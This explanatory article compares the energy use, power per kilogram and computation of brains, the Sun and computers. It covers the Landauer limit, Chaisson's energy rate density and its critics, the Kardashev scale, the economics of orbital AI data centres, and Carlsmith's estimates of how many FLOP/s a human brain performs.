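# Comparing brains, stars and computers by orders of magnitude, and what this shows about what can be built

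## The quantities compared: energy, power and computation

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while the fastest supercomputers draw tens of millions of watts. The Sun has released energy by nuclear fusion for billions of years, but no power station yet sells electricity from fusion. Writers on technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), often use such comparisons to argue that some machine is near, far off or impossible. These arguments depend on what a natural example proves about a manufactured device meant to do the same job.

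How brains, stars and computers compare depends partly on which quantity is measured. The values span such a wide range that people count the differences in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Three orders of magnitude is about a thousandfold difference (10³), and six is about a millionfold (10⁶). With differences this large, a comparison can still hold when a figure is off by half.

### Energy and power

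Energy is an amount, measured in joules. Power is the energy used or released per second, measured in watts, so one watt is one joule per second. For example, food labels list energy, and light bulbs are rated by power.

Eric Chaisson (2014), in *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, put the brain's energy needs at about 400 kilocalories a day. At 4,184 joules per kilocalorie, that is about 1.7 million joules. Dividing by the 86,400 seconds in a day gives about 19 joules per second, or a power of roughly 20 W.

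A comparison of power or energy can mislead if it leaves out how long each system runs. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, draws about 30 million watts (30 megawatts, MW), about 1.5 million times the brain's power. Yet a brain that runs for twenty years uses about as much energy as El Capitan does in seven minutes. Anyone who compares a person's education with a computer's calculation has to say whether the figures are in watts or joules.

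### Ten powers, from a neuron to the Sun

| | Power (watts) | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron (nerve cell) | 3×10⁻¹⁰ | The brain's fuel divided by its number of neurons |
| Human brain | about 20 | The whole organ; sources range from 12 to 25 |
| Human body | about 100 | 84 at rest, 116 on a diet of 2,400 kilocalories a day |
| One AI accelerator chip | about 2×10³ | The chip with its share of the server around it |
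| Exascale supercomputer | 1.6×10⁷ to 4.2×10⁷ | The five machines that exceed or equal 10¹⁸ operations per second on the standard test |
| Largest AI data centre now running | 1.0×10⁹ | Capacity for computing hardware, without cooling |
| US electricity generation | 5×10¹¹ | Average over a year |
| World energy use | 2×10¹³ | All fuels and electricity, average over a year |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7×10¹⁷ | At the top of the atmosphere |
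| The Sun | 3.8×10²⁶ | Everything it radiates, in all directions |

The figure for a neuron is an average. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, divided the glucose used by the brains of six rodent and primate species by the number of neurons in each. The number of neurons varied more than a thousandfold between mouse and human, but the glucose used per neuron varied only by a factor of 1.4. The average was about 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, or 3×10⁻¹⁰ W per neuron, including the energy used by supporting cells. Neurons within one brain vary much more. A neuron in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, uses nearly twenty times as much energy as one in the cerebellum, at the back of the head.

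Researchers estimate the brain's power by measuring the oxygen or glucose it takes from the blood and converting the result into watts. According to the review *Synapses*, the brain takes about 49 of the 250 millilitres of oxygen that a resting adult uses each minute, which is the source of the familiar "one fifth of the body's energy". Many authors then multiply that fifth by the power of the whole body, for which they use different figures. Open Oregon's *Efficiency of the Human Body*, a textbook chapter, lists the brain at 16 W and 19% of the resting total, which implies 84 W for the body. One calculation in Hypertextbook's *Power of a Human Brain* starts from a diet of 2,400 kilocalories a day, or 116 W, and arrives at 23 W for the brain. That probably overstates the brain's use, because the one-fifth share holds for a body at rest, and a day's food also fuels walking and lifting. By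 the same method, a small adult who uses 1,350 kilocalories a day at rest would have a 13 W brain, close to the 12 W in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023).

Estimates of the brain's power also depend on whether they are calculated from glucose or oxygen use. Herculano-Houzel's glucose budget for 86 billion neurons is 516 kilocalories a day, or 25 W, whereas the oxygen figure in the same paper converts to about 18 W. Together, the differences between estimates amount to a factor of two, which could change the result of a comparison with a 30 W chip but not with a supercomputer.

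A larger discrepancy arises if we count only the part of the brain's 20 W that goes to computing. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, separated the energy a neuron uses to compute from the energy it uses to send signals over a distance. Their preprint, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives 0.1 W for computation in the cortex and 3.5 W for long-distance communication. Either might be the right number for some purpose, but comparing 0.1 W with the full draw of a supercomputer, including wiring and memory, would compare a part with a whole.

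TOP500 (2026), which ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year, lists five exascale systems. They draw from 15.8 MW (JUPITER Booster in Germany) to 42.2 MW (LineShine in Shenzhen, China). The top ten did not change between the June and November 2026 rankings, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026).

AI data centres are larger and harder to measure from outside. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, at about 1,037 MW. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, bases its estimates on satellite images, permits and chip counts, and expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The figure is the power that the computing hardware can draw, which may be more than it draws on a given day. It excludes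 cooling. Adding Epoch's default allowance of about 20% for operators such as Amazon would bring the site's peak to about 1,240 MW. The heart, lungs and gut support the brain in a similar way, so a comparison that includes cooling should arguably use the whole body's 100 W.

Dividing a site's power by its number of chips gives the power in the row for a single accelerator, a processor built for the arithmetic of AI. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) lists Meta's Aiken site at 129 MW with 58,300 Nvidia B300 chips, or 2.2 kilowatts per chip. Anthropic's Lake Mariner site has 125,600 Google TPU v7 chips on 210 MW, or 1.7 kilowatts per chip. Both figures include each chip's share of the power for memory, networking and other server hardware, so the chip alone draws less.

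The last four rows are rounded from standard figures. Each year, US power stations generate roughly 4,400 billion kilowatt-hours, and the world uses about 600 billion billion joules of all forms of energy. The world figure counts much of the fuel before engines and power stations lose part of its energy as heat, so it is higher than the amount of useful work done. The sunlight figure is the intensity above the atmosphere, about 1,361 W per square metre, multiplied by Earth's cross-sectional area. Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's output.

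### FLOP and FLOP/s

Computation also has an amount and a rate. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. JUPITER Booster runs at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on the TOP500 test, so in a day it performs about 8.6×10²² FLOP. Many authors write "FLOPS" for the rate and "FLOPs" for the amount, so readers often have to work out from context which they mean.

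A FLOP is a less fixed unit than a joule, because the numbers it operates on can be long or short. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) gives three speeds for Lux, a new machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee: 3.17×10¹⁷ FLOP/s with 64-bit numbers, 2×10¹⁹ with 8-bit numbers and 4×10¹⁹ with 4-bit numbers. The highest is 126 times the lowest. Scientific simulation usually needs the long numbers, but much AI work can use the short ones.

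A computer's measured speed depends on the task as well as the precision. LineShine reaches 2.2×10¹⁸ FLOP/s on the test that sets the TOP500 ranking, which solves a dense system of equations and keeps the processors busy. It reaches only 2.2×10¹⁶, a hundredth as much, on a second test in which the processors spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. A FLOP/s figure is therefore incomplete without the task and the precision, and so is any comparison that uses it to measure a computer against a brain, which does not do decimal arithmetic at any precision.

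### Two meanings of "power"

In everyday speech a powerful computer is a fast one, but in physics it would be one that uses a lot of electricity. Mark Fischetti, writing in *Scientific American*, called Fujitsu's K machine the world's most powerful supercomputer because of its speed, and noted that it used enough electricity for 10,000 homes. His meaning is clear, but an argument can mislead if the word changes meaning halfway through. For example, the New Carlisle data centre has the power of fifty million brains, measured in watts, but it does not follow that it can do the thinking of fifty million people.

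Power and speed are only loosely related in real machines. El Capitan and Japan's Fugaku both draw about 30 MW, but El Capitan is four times as fast. Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, draws almost two and a half times as much power as JUPITER Booster for nearly the same speed. Among AI data centres, a site with more power can have less computing capacity. In Epoch AI's November figures, New Carlisle has 1,037 MW and the equivalent of 818,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, has 824 MW and the equivalent of 1,019,000. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) lists Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the world's largest AI data centre by computing capacity.

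*Brain-Inspired Computing Can Help Us Create Faster, More Energy-Efficient Devices*, an article by Advait Madhavan from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, contains a widely repeated form of the comparison. Madhavan wrote that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁸ operations per second on 20 W, while the Frontier supercomputer needs a million times more power to do the same. He meant watts, though elsewhere in the article he used "power" for computing ability. The ratio of watts is sound, but the claim of equal speed is much weaker. When a reader asked how anyone had measured the brain's speed, Madhavan called the calculation back of the envelope and gave a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations per second. At the bottom of that range, Frontier would be a thousand times faster than the brain and would use a thousand times more energy per operation, rather than a million.

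From here on, "power" means watts, and computers have a speed.

### The Landauer limit

Dividing watts by FLOP/s gives the energy of one operation. For El Capitan that is about 1.6×10⁻¹¹ joules. Physics sets a floor under one kind of step in a computation, the erasure of information. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit must release a least amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2

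Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. The 2 comes from a bit's two possible states. Erasure resets either state to the same one, which lowers the disorder (entropy) of the memory by k ln 2, and the surroundings must take up at least that much entropy as heat. At body temperature, 310 K, the limit is 3×10⁻²¹ joules. A device at that temperature running on 20 W could therefore erase at most 7×10²¹ bits per second.

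El Capitan uses about five billion times as much energy per operation as the limit for one bit. This ratio doesn't exactly measure waste, because an operation on 64-bit numbers involves many bits. A reversible computer, which never discards information, could in principle use less energy than this limit, although *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* calls this unlikely at the speeds that ordinary processors need.

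Published estimates of how close the brain comes to the Landauer limit differ by about eight orders of magnitude. Levy and Calvert found that a neuron's computation uses about 10⁸ times as much energy as the physical ideal. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* (2026) instead puts the brain's Landauer limit at 2.37 W and its actual use for computing and communication at about 3 W, only 1.26 times the minimum. The second result assumes that each new stretch of a neuron's changing voltage erases all the information in the previous one, and it uses the paper's maximum estimate of that information. If the brain doesn't use most of the detail in the voltage, the minimum would be lower and the brain would no longer appear close to it. The dispute is over how many bits a brain erases, not over the limit itself, and without that number nobody can say how efficient the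 brain is by this standard.

### What a comparison can be offered as

The same pair of numbers can serve as a description, a bound, an estimate of cost or evidence that something is possible. A description only compares two amounts, as in the statement that El Capitan draws about 1.5 million times as much power as a brain.

An upper bound on what a task requires is an amount known to be enough, and a lower bound is an amount below which the task cannot succeed. A brain runs on about 20 W, so that is an upper bound on the power needed for the work it does. The Landauer limit gives a lower bound of 3 W for erasing 10²¹ bits a second at body temperature.

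A power estimate applies to one particular method of computation. *AHaH Computing* (2014) extrapolated from an IBM simulation of a billion neurons, which it estimated drew 2.9 MW, and concluded that simulating a human-sized cortex in real time would take over 7 GW.

The usual evidence that something is possible is an existence proof, an argument that points to an existing instance of it. For example, the existence of brains shows that some arrangement of matter can think on 20 W.

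Confusing these leads to large errors. If the 7 billion watts were a lower bound on the power that thinking requires, the human brain could not think, because it runs on 20 W, less than a hundred-millionth of that. It would also be a mistake to assume that the first machine to do the same work will probably need only 20 W, because that figure only shows how much power is enough for a brain.

### Three kinds of possibility

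"Possible" also has several meanings. Something is physically possible if the laws of nature allow it. It is feasible as engineering if people can build it with knowledge, materials and tools that they have or can get in a stated time. It is economically viable if it is worth the cost compared with the alternatives.

A swarm of solar collectors that surrounds the Sun and catches all its light is physically possible but not feasible. Nobody could build it this century, and the parts alone might take the material of a small planet. Making gold from bismuth is feasible but not viable. In 1980, Glenn Seaborg and colleagues at Berkeley used a particle accelerator to make gold a few atoms at a time, at a cost far above the price of mined gold.

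*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* argues that a machine far beyond human intelligence would use too much energy to be built with present semiconductor technology, but is not impossible in principle. People dispute this case, and one can reject the energy estimate and still accept the distinction between feasibility and physical possibility. Unlike the laws of nature, feasibility changes over time, so a claim that something is infeasible needs to specify by what date.

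A machine that uses far more power than a brain may still be worth running, depending on the price of the alternative. Suppose a machine did a person's job on 20 kilowatts, a thousand times the brain's power. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost two dollars an hour, well below most wages in rich countries. At ten thousand times the brain's power, the electricity would cost twenty dollars an hour, and whether that was cheaper than a person's wage would depend on the job.

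## The Sun's output and power per kilogram

The Sun gives off about 2×10²⁵ times as much power as a human brain uses, but it is also about 10³⁰ times as heavy. Dividing each system's power by its mass reverses the ranking:

- Sun: 3.8×10²⁶ W ÷ 2.0×10³⁰ kg = 1.9×10⁻⁴ W/kg
- Human body: 100 W ÷ 70 kg = 1.4 W/kg
- Human brain: 20 W ÷ 1.4 kg = 14 W/kg

A kilogram of brain uses about 75,000 times as much power as an average kilogram of the Sun releases. A crowd of people with the mass of the Sun would give off 7,500 times as much heat as the Sun does.

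Fusion happens only in the Sun's core, which lowers the average for the whole Sun, but even at the centre standard solar models give only about 280 W per cubic metre. A person giving off 100 W from 0.07 cubic metres produces 1,400 W per cubic metre, and a brain produces 14,000. The gas at the Sun's centre is 150 times as dense as water, so it produces only about 0.002 W per kilogram. The power is so low because two protons almost never fuse when they collide.

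The Sun is hot despite this weak source because it is so large. It has about 330 billion kilograms of gas behind each square metre of its surface, and the heat from all that gas has to leave through that square metre, at a rate of 63 million watts. A person has only about 40 kilograms behind each square metre of skin.

The Sun produces little power per kilogram, but it releases a lot of energy per kilogram because it shines for so long. Over ten billion years, each kilogram of it will release about 6×10¹³ joules, more than a million times as much as burning a kilogram of petrol.

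### Energy rate density as a measure of complexity

Eric Chaisson, an astrophysicist at Harvard, calls power per kilogram "energy rate density" and argues that it measures complexity, by which he means roughly how intricate and varied a system's interacting parts are. In *Energy Flows in Low-Entropy Complex Systems* (2015), he reasoned that any ordered system needs a flow of energy to keep from decaying into disorder, and that more intricate systems need more energy flow per kilogram. Total energy would not work as a measure because a star has far more of it than a flower, and neither would the number of genes, since humans have about 22,300 and apples about 57,000.

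The values below come from *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* and Chaisson's *Energy Rate Density as a Complexity Metric and Evolutionary Driver* (2011). Chaisson uses ergs per second per gram, and dividing these values by 10,000 converts them to watts per kilogram.

| System | Chaisson's value (W/kg) | Mass in the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Milky Way | 10⁻⁵ | Stars, gas and dark matter |
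| Sun | 2×10⁻⁴ | The whole star |
| Plants, on average | 0.09 | Living plants |
| Reptiles | 0.3 | Whole bodies |
| Human body | 2 | A 65 kg adult on 2,800 kilocalories a day |
| Birds in flight | 9 | Whole bodies |
| Human brain | 15 | The organ alone |
| Human society | 50 | People only, without buildings or machines |
| Cars and computers | about 100 | The machine |
| Boeing 747 | 2,700 | The aircraft |

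Systems lower in the table mostly appeared later, and Chaisson reads the rising values as a record of growing complexity over the universe's 14 billion years. He accepts that a jet aircraft may be a hundred times more complex than a thinking mammal, but he does not claim that the values measure intelligence.

Some of Chaisson's arithmetic is imprecise, but this doesn't change the order of the table. He gives the 747 a power of 110 MW and a mass of 180 tonnes, which works out at about 600 W/kg, not 2,700. He also wrote that energy rate densities for people and their society are about a million times those of stars and galaxies. By his own figures, a person's is ten thousand times the Sun's, and only the ratio of society to a galaxy passes a million.

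### Flames, bacteria and bare chips

A 50-gram candle releases roughly 80 W, or 1,600 W/kg, over a hundred times the value for a brain. If we count only the glowing gas, which weighs less than a milligram, the flame exceeds 10⁸ W/kg. A kilogram of TNT releases about 4 million joules in under ten microseconds, so it briefly exceeds 10¹¹ W/kg. Candles and explosives are both simpler than a brain, so higher power per kilogram does not imply greater complexity.

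Chaisson answers that every kind of system has an optimal range. With too little energy a system can't maintain itself, and with too much it breaks apart, as a star does in a supernova, so a high value indicates complexity only in a system that can sustain it. *Dissipative systems have a maximum energy rate density of 10⁵ W/kg* (2024) offers some support. It plots power against mass for systems from a synthetic molecular engine to the observable universe, and finds a boundary near 100,000 W/kg between stable systems and explosive ones such as atomic weapons.

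That rules out the TNT but not the candle, which burns steadily for hours. It also doesn't rule out cases well inside the stable range. Solis (2023), in *Reexamining “Free Energy Rate Density” as a Complexity Metric*, took several from Chaisson's book *Cosmic Evolution* (2001). The soil bacterium Azotobacter can reach 1,000 W/kg and the gut bacterium *E. coli* 100 W/kg, whereas the average plant uses 0.09 W/kg. Chaisson suggested that Azotobacter can sustain its high rate because it turns into a dormant spore when food is scarce. Solis replied that *E. coli* forms no spores, and that plants can also lie dormant for long periods as seeds.

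Stars and living things also overlap in power per kilogram. In Chaisson's figures, a star of ten solar masses produces 0.06 W/kg while it fuses hydrogen and 0.4 W/kg while it fuses oxygen, shortly before it explodes. The later figure is higher than a lizard's, which makes the star more complex than a lizard by this measure.

Chaisson's figures for human activities are stranger. *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities* (2012) lists fishing at 3 W/kg, playing the violin at 5, cutting down a tree at 8 and riding a bicycle at 20. Chaisson attributed the cyclist's high figure to the difficulty of balancing. Solis pointed out that a cyclist moves the body's weight with the large leg muscles, and that balancing adds little to the energy used. A violinist's fine control of small muscles takes years to learn but uses hardly any energy.

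A computer chip's power per kilogram depends almost entirely on what else is weighed with it. According to Solis, *Cosmic Evolution* gave Intel's Pentium II chip about 10⁷ W/kg and concluded that such chips were more complex than brains. A Pentium II drew roughly 30 W, so that figure implies a mass of 3 milligrams, about right for the thin layer of silicon that holds the transistors. Chaisson's later work gives computers about 100 W/kg, five orders of magnitude lower.

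Nvidia's H100, a newer chip, shows the same spread. It draws up to 700 W, and its bare silicon weighs about 1.5 grams, which makes nearly 500,000 W/kg. The DGX H100 server, which contains eight of these chips with memory, fans and power supplies, draws up to 10.2 kilowatts and weighs 130 kilograms. That is 78 W/kg, about five times the value for a brain. Including the cooling plant, transformers and building would lower the figure further. The cooling should be included because without it, the silicon at full power would heat up by several hundred degrees a second. The equivalent for a brain is to count the whole body, which gives 1.4 W/kg.

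Popular versions of the comparison tend to use the chip alone. A post on Kevin Kelly's blog, The Technium, describes the computer chip as "the most energetically active thing in the known universe", comparable to a nuclear explosion spread over a second. The calculation assumes that a one-megaton bomb releases 10¹⁷ ergs. The correct figure is about 4×10²² ergs, so even spread over a second, the explosion's power per kilogram is several hundred thousand times the chip's.

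Society's value depends on a similar choice. Chaisson divides the 19 trillion watts that civilisation uses by the mass of its people alone. He argues that nobody counts clothes when weighing a body, or the body when weighing a brain. But the 20 W for a brain excludes the rest of the body's energy use, while the 19 trillion watts include what engines, furnaces and buildings use. Emily Elhacham and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2020 that everything people have built weighs about 1.1 trillion tonnes. Including that mass lowers society's value from 50 W/kg to about 0.02 W/kg, below that of the average plant.

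### What the critics object to

Many of these cases would be tolerable if Chaisson's measure generally agreed with some independent measure of complexity. Solis's main complaint is that Chaisson never checks whether it does. Solis compares this to someone inventing a test for heart attacks, claiming that it catches every one, and counting whatever it detects as a heart attack. His example is the Pentium, which ranks as more complex than the brain only because its energy rate density is higher.

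A second complaint is that the measure counts wasted energy. Chaisson's argument is about free energy, the part that can do useful work, but Solis notes that Chaisson's figures are for total energy, including what a system loses as heat. By this measure, halving a chip's power without changing its speed or mass would halve its complexity, and an efficient brain scores lower than a wasteful one that does the same work.

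A more sympathetic reviewer in American Scientist (2001) praised Chaisson for proposing a quantity that people can measure in real systems, but objected that order rises with energy rate density only up to a point and then falls. We therefore cannot conclude from the values alone that a human brain is more complex than the Sun.

Chaisson had answered such objections before Solis wrote. In *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, he argued that exceptions and overlaps are normal in an untidy universe, and that he was claiming a general trend, not an exact law. Some critics disliked seeing machines ranked above people, and he replied that this was a prejudice in favour of humans, since machines fly and calculate in ways that bodies cannot.

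The reply about exceptions is fair, since a trend can hold despite a few unusual bacteria. The appeal to optimal ranges is weaker. Chaisson finds the range for each kind of system by looking at which ones survive, so he has to know what kind of system it is before he can interpret its value. Energy rate density is therefore a reasonable description of how concentrated a system's energy use is, but a poor basis for ranking a chip against a brain. It also doesn't indicate how hard a system is to build, since a candle flame has a high value and is easy to produce.

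### The Kardashev scale

A star's total output matters when people ask how far a civilisation could grow. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev classified civilisations by the power they use, to estimate how strong a radio signal they might send. A Type I civilisation uses about 4×10¹² W, roughly the world's consumption in 1964. Type II uses the whole output of its star, about 4×10²⁶ W, and Type III uses that of its galaxy, about 4×10³⁷ W.

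The steps are so large that nearly every civilisation would fall between them. Carl Sagan, the American astronomer, proposed a formula in 1973 that fills the gaps:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

P is the power in watts. Each increase of 0.1 in K means ten times as much power, and the threshold for Type I rises to 10¹⁶ W. World energy use is 2×10¹³ W, so log₁₀ P is 13.3 and K is 0.73. This is below Type I on the revised scale, but humanity passed Kardashev's original threshold long ago.

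If energy use grew by 2% a year, it would reach Sagan's Type I in a little over 300 years and Type II in about 1,500. The heat would cause trouble well before that. Chaisson (2014), in *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, calculated how much this heat would warm the Earth even without greenhouse gases. The land, sea and air absorb about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. The heat a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so releasing an extra 4% of that amount, or 4,800 trillion watts, would warm the surface by about 3°C. Energy use growing at 2% a year would reach that level in about 280 years. By the same formula, a Type I civilisation that released its 10¹⁶ W on the ground would warm the Earth by nearly 6°C.

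Using sunlight that already falls on the Earth adds little to this heat, but Chaisson warned that collecting 4% more in space and beaming it down would cause the same 3°C rise, because that light would otherwise have missed the planet. A computer in orbit avoids this problem because it sends down data and radiates its heat into space. But data centres use tens of billions of watts, tens of thousands of times less than the power in Chaisson's calculation, so the heating of the Earth is not yet a reason to move them into orbit.

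The scale also doesn't measure what the energy achieves. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar travel, describes work by the astrophysicists Greg Laughlin and Fred Adams on a "computational energy crisis", the point at which computing would need more power than is available. Its timing depends on the energy per operation as well as the number of operations. Today's supercomputers still use so much more energy per operation than the Landauer limit that designers could in principle improve efficiency by several orders of magnitude before they needed a larger share of the Sun's output. *Energy requirements of the singularity* likewise allows that accelerating technological change could need less energy over time, if efficiency improved fast enough.

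### Sunlight for computing in orbit

Since 2025, companies that want to put AI data centres in orbit have cited the Sun's output as a reason to do so. When Google announced its research project Suncatcher in November 2025, it noted that the Sun emits more than 100 trillion times as much power as humanity's total electricity production. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres, and called them a first step towards a Kardashev Type II civilisation.

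Google's ratio is correct, because the world generates about 3.5×10¹² W of electricity and the Sun's 3.8×10²⁶ W is about 10¹⁴ times that. But a panel near the Earth receives 1,361 W per square metre however much light the Sun sends in other directions. A panel in orbit gets stronger sunlight for more hours because it avoids night, cloud and the atmosphere. Google estimates that it yields up to eight times as much energy as the same panel on the ground, and the business case depends on this factor rather than on the Sun's total output.

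SpaceX's reference to Kardashev is harder to justify. When the company took over Elon Musk's AI firm xAI in February 2026, Musk described launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, with 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne, which would add 100 billion watts (100 gigawatts, GW) each year. A year of these launches would raise humanity's K by about 0.0002. At the same 100 W/kg, satellites that used the Sun's entire output would weigh 3.8×10²⁴ kg, nearly two thirds of the mass of the Earth. Collectors closer to the Sun could be much lighter, but nobody knows how to build them on that scale.

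A more useful test is the area of solar cells needed to produce one gigawatt, which is about 3 square kilometres at 25% efficiency. Chaisson wrote in 2014 that ordinary solar cells were under 20% efficient and might someday reach 40%, and he put the limit for any conceivable solar device at about 70%. Starcloud, an American start-up, has proposed a 5 GW station with a square of panels 4 kilometres on a side. That is 312 W per square metre, which is consistent with an efficiency of about 23%.

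Almost all of that electricity turns into heat. A satellite can lose this heat only by radiation, because a vacuum carries none away by contact. A flat radiator at 27°C sheds about 830 W per square metre of panel, counting both faces and ignoring heat absorbed from the Sun and the Earth. A gigawatt therefore needs at least 1.2 square kilometres of radiator. Hotter radiators can be smaller, but the chips have to tolerate the temperature. None of this is physically impossible, and cooling takes less area than collecting the light.

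The cost of launching the equipment is a harder constraint, and here power per kilogram is the right quantity to use. At Musk's 100 W/kg, equipment producing a gigawatt would weigh 10,000 tonnes. Google expects that launch prices may fall below $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s, which would bring the launch cost to $2 billion. At $2,000 per kilogram, nearer to recent prices, it would be $20 billion. On the ground, a gigawatt of electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $4.4 billion over five years, a typical working life for a satellite in low orbit. At launch prices above about $440 per kilogram, launch alone would therefore cost more than the electricity it saves, without counting the panels and radiators.

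Published estimates disagree mainly because they assume different launch costs and masses. Starcloud's 2024 white paper put the cost of running a 40 MW cluster for ten years, excluding chips, at $8.2 million in orbit and $167 million on land. The orbital figure included $5 million for the launch. At 100 W/kg the cluster would weigh 400 tonnes, so launch prices would have to fall to about $12 per kilogram to meet that budget. Andrew McCalip, an aerospace engineer, found in a cost model he published in late 2025 that a gigawatt in orbit would cost roughly three times as much as one on the ground. Google, whose forecast falls between these two, expects that at $200 per kilogram, launching and running an orbital data centre would cost roughly as much as the energy for an equivalent one on Earth.

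## Estimates of how much computation a human brain performs

Nobody has measured a brain's speed in FLOP/s. Engineers measure a computer's speed by timing a program with a known number of operations, but a brain can't run such a program. Researchers instead estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer with the right software to do the same tasks as well as a brain. The computer doesn't have to use the brain's mechanisms to count as a functional match.

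In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith used four methods to estimate how much computation a human brain performs, after consulting more than 30 experts. He trained as a philosopher and wrote the study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving.

Carlsmith compares the question to planning a brick bridge over a river where the only existing bridge is steel. The builder can work out a number of bricks that would be enough to do the job of the steel. This isn't necessarily the smallest number that could span the river, and it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to. A FLOP/s figure for the brain is likewise an amount that should be enough to do the brain's tasks, so it is an upper bound on what those tasks require.

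The tasks are defined by inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour. Whether the machine would be conscious is a separate matter. Carlsmith also assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough to keep its processors busy, though real computers often can't move data that fast.

### Counting spikes

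Neurons communicate by spikes, short electrical pulses that travel along a fibre to junctions called synapses. A spike arriving at a synapse raises or lowers the voltage of the next neuron, which fires its own spike if the voltage gets high enough. The method Carlsmith trusts most counts these arrivals and assigns some number of arithmetic operations to each.

The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. How often an average neuron fires is less certain. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates used 100 as the average. But spikes cost energy, and Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of only 1.8 per second would take more than the whole brain normally uses. He put the average in the cortex at 0.16. Carlsmith uses a range of 0.1 to 1:

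10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals per second

In the simplest model, each spike arriving at a synapse takes one FLOP, which adds the synapse's strength to the neuron's voltage. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough, because most studies suggest that a synapse's strength holds only a few bits of information. His high estimate allows 100 FLOP per arrival to cover effects that the simple model leaves out, such as the way each change in voltage builds up and fades. The resulting range is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

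A program also has to work out when each neuron fires. This looks like a small extra cost, since there are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses. But a program that updates every neuron each millisecond does so a thousand times a second, while an average synapse receives at most one spike in that time, so the two costs are similar. The total depends on how detailed the model of each neuron is:

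| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold, updated every 10 milliseconds | 10² | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's model, with two equations | 1.3×10⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model of the currents that make a spike | 1.2×10⁶ | 10¹⁷ |
| Seven-layer artificial network | 2×10¹⁰ | 2×10²¹ |
| Detailed simulation of the cell and its branches | very roughly 10¹³ | 10²⁴ |

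Carlsmith considers the Hodgkin–Huxley model more than the tasks require, and expects many computational neuroscientists to agree, so he again stops at 10¹⁷.

Brains also learn, mostly by changing the strengths of synapses. Nobody knows the rule they follow, but the candidates that Carlsmith takes most seriously would fit within the same 1 to 100 FLOP per arrival. For example, each step of the standard training method for artificial networks takes about twice as much computation as running the network without learning. The brain also uses slower chemical signals, but these probably add little computation because they are rarer and less precisely targeted. A neuron may need several hundred spikes, for example, to release one packet of neuropeptides, one type of these signals.

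Carlsmith's range therefore stays at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. At least eight earlier authors arrived at figures between 10¹² and 10¹⁷. They all multiplied a number of synapses by a firing rate, so an error in that approach would affect every estimate, and their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

### The complexity of a single neuron

The largest figures in the table depend on what happens in dendrites, the branching fibres that carry most of a neuron's synapses. Dendrites can produce spikes of their own, so a branch may respond to a particular combination of inputs and not just to their sum. Simple models leave this out and treat dendrites as wires that pass signals to the cell body.

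In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues fed random inputs to a detailed simulation of one kind of cortical neuron and trained artificial networks to predict its spikes to the millisecond. Accurate prediction required a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. When they removed the effects of NMDA receptors from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. Running a seven-layer network for every neuron in the brain would take about 2×10²¹ FLOP/s.

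Carlsmith found this suggestive but gave several reasons for doubt. The researchers had looked for a network that worked, not for the smallest one, and they said a much smaller one might exist. Their network also predicted the exact voltage of a simulated cell, and the cell's function in the brain may not depend on that much detail. Even if predicting a neuron takes a large network, the neuron may not be able to do everything the network can, just as a hurricane can't do the work of the supercomputer that it may take to predict it. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this directly by teaching a living neuron to recognise handwritten digits.

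Later work supports the first of these doubts. In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same simulated neuron using a model with fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, compared with millions in the earlier network. If each of these numbers is used in one multiplication and one addition every millisecond, the whole brain would need about 2×10¹⁸ FLOP/s. That is a thousandth of the 2020 figure, but still above Carlsmith's range.

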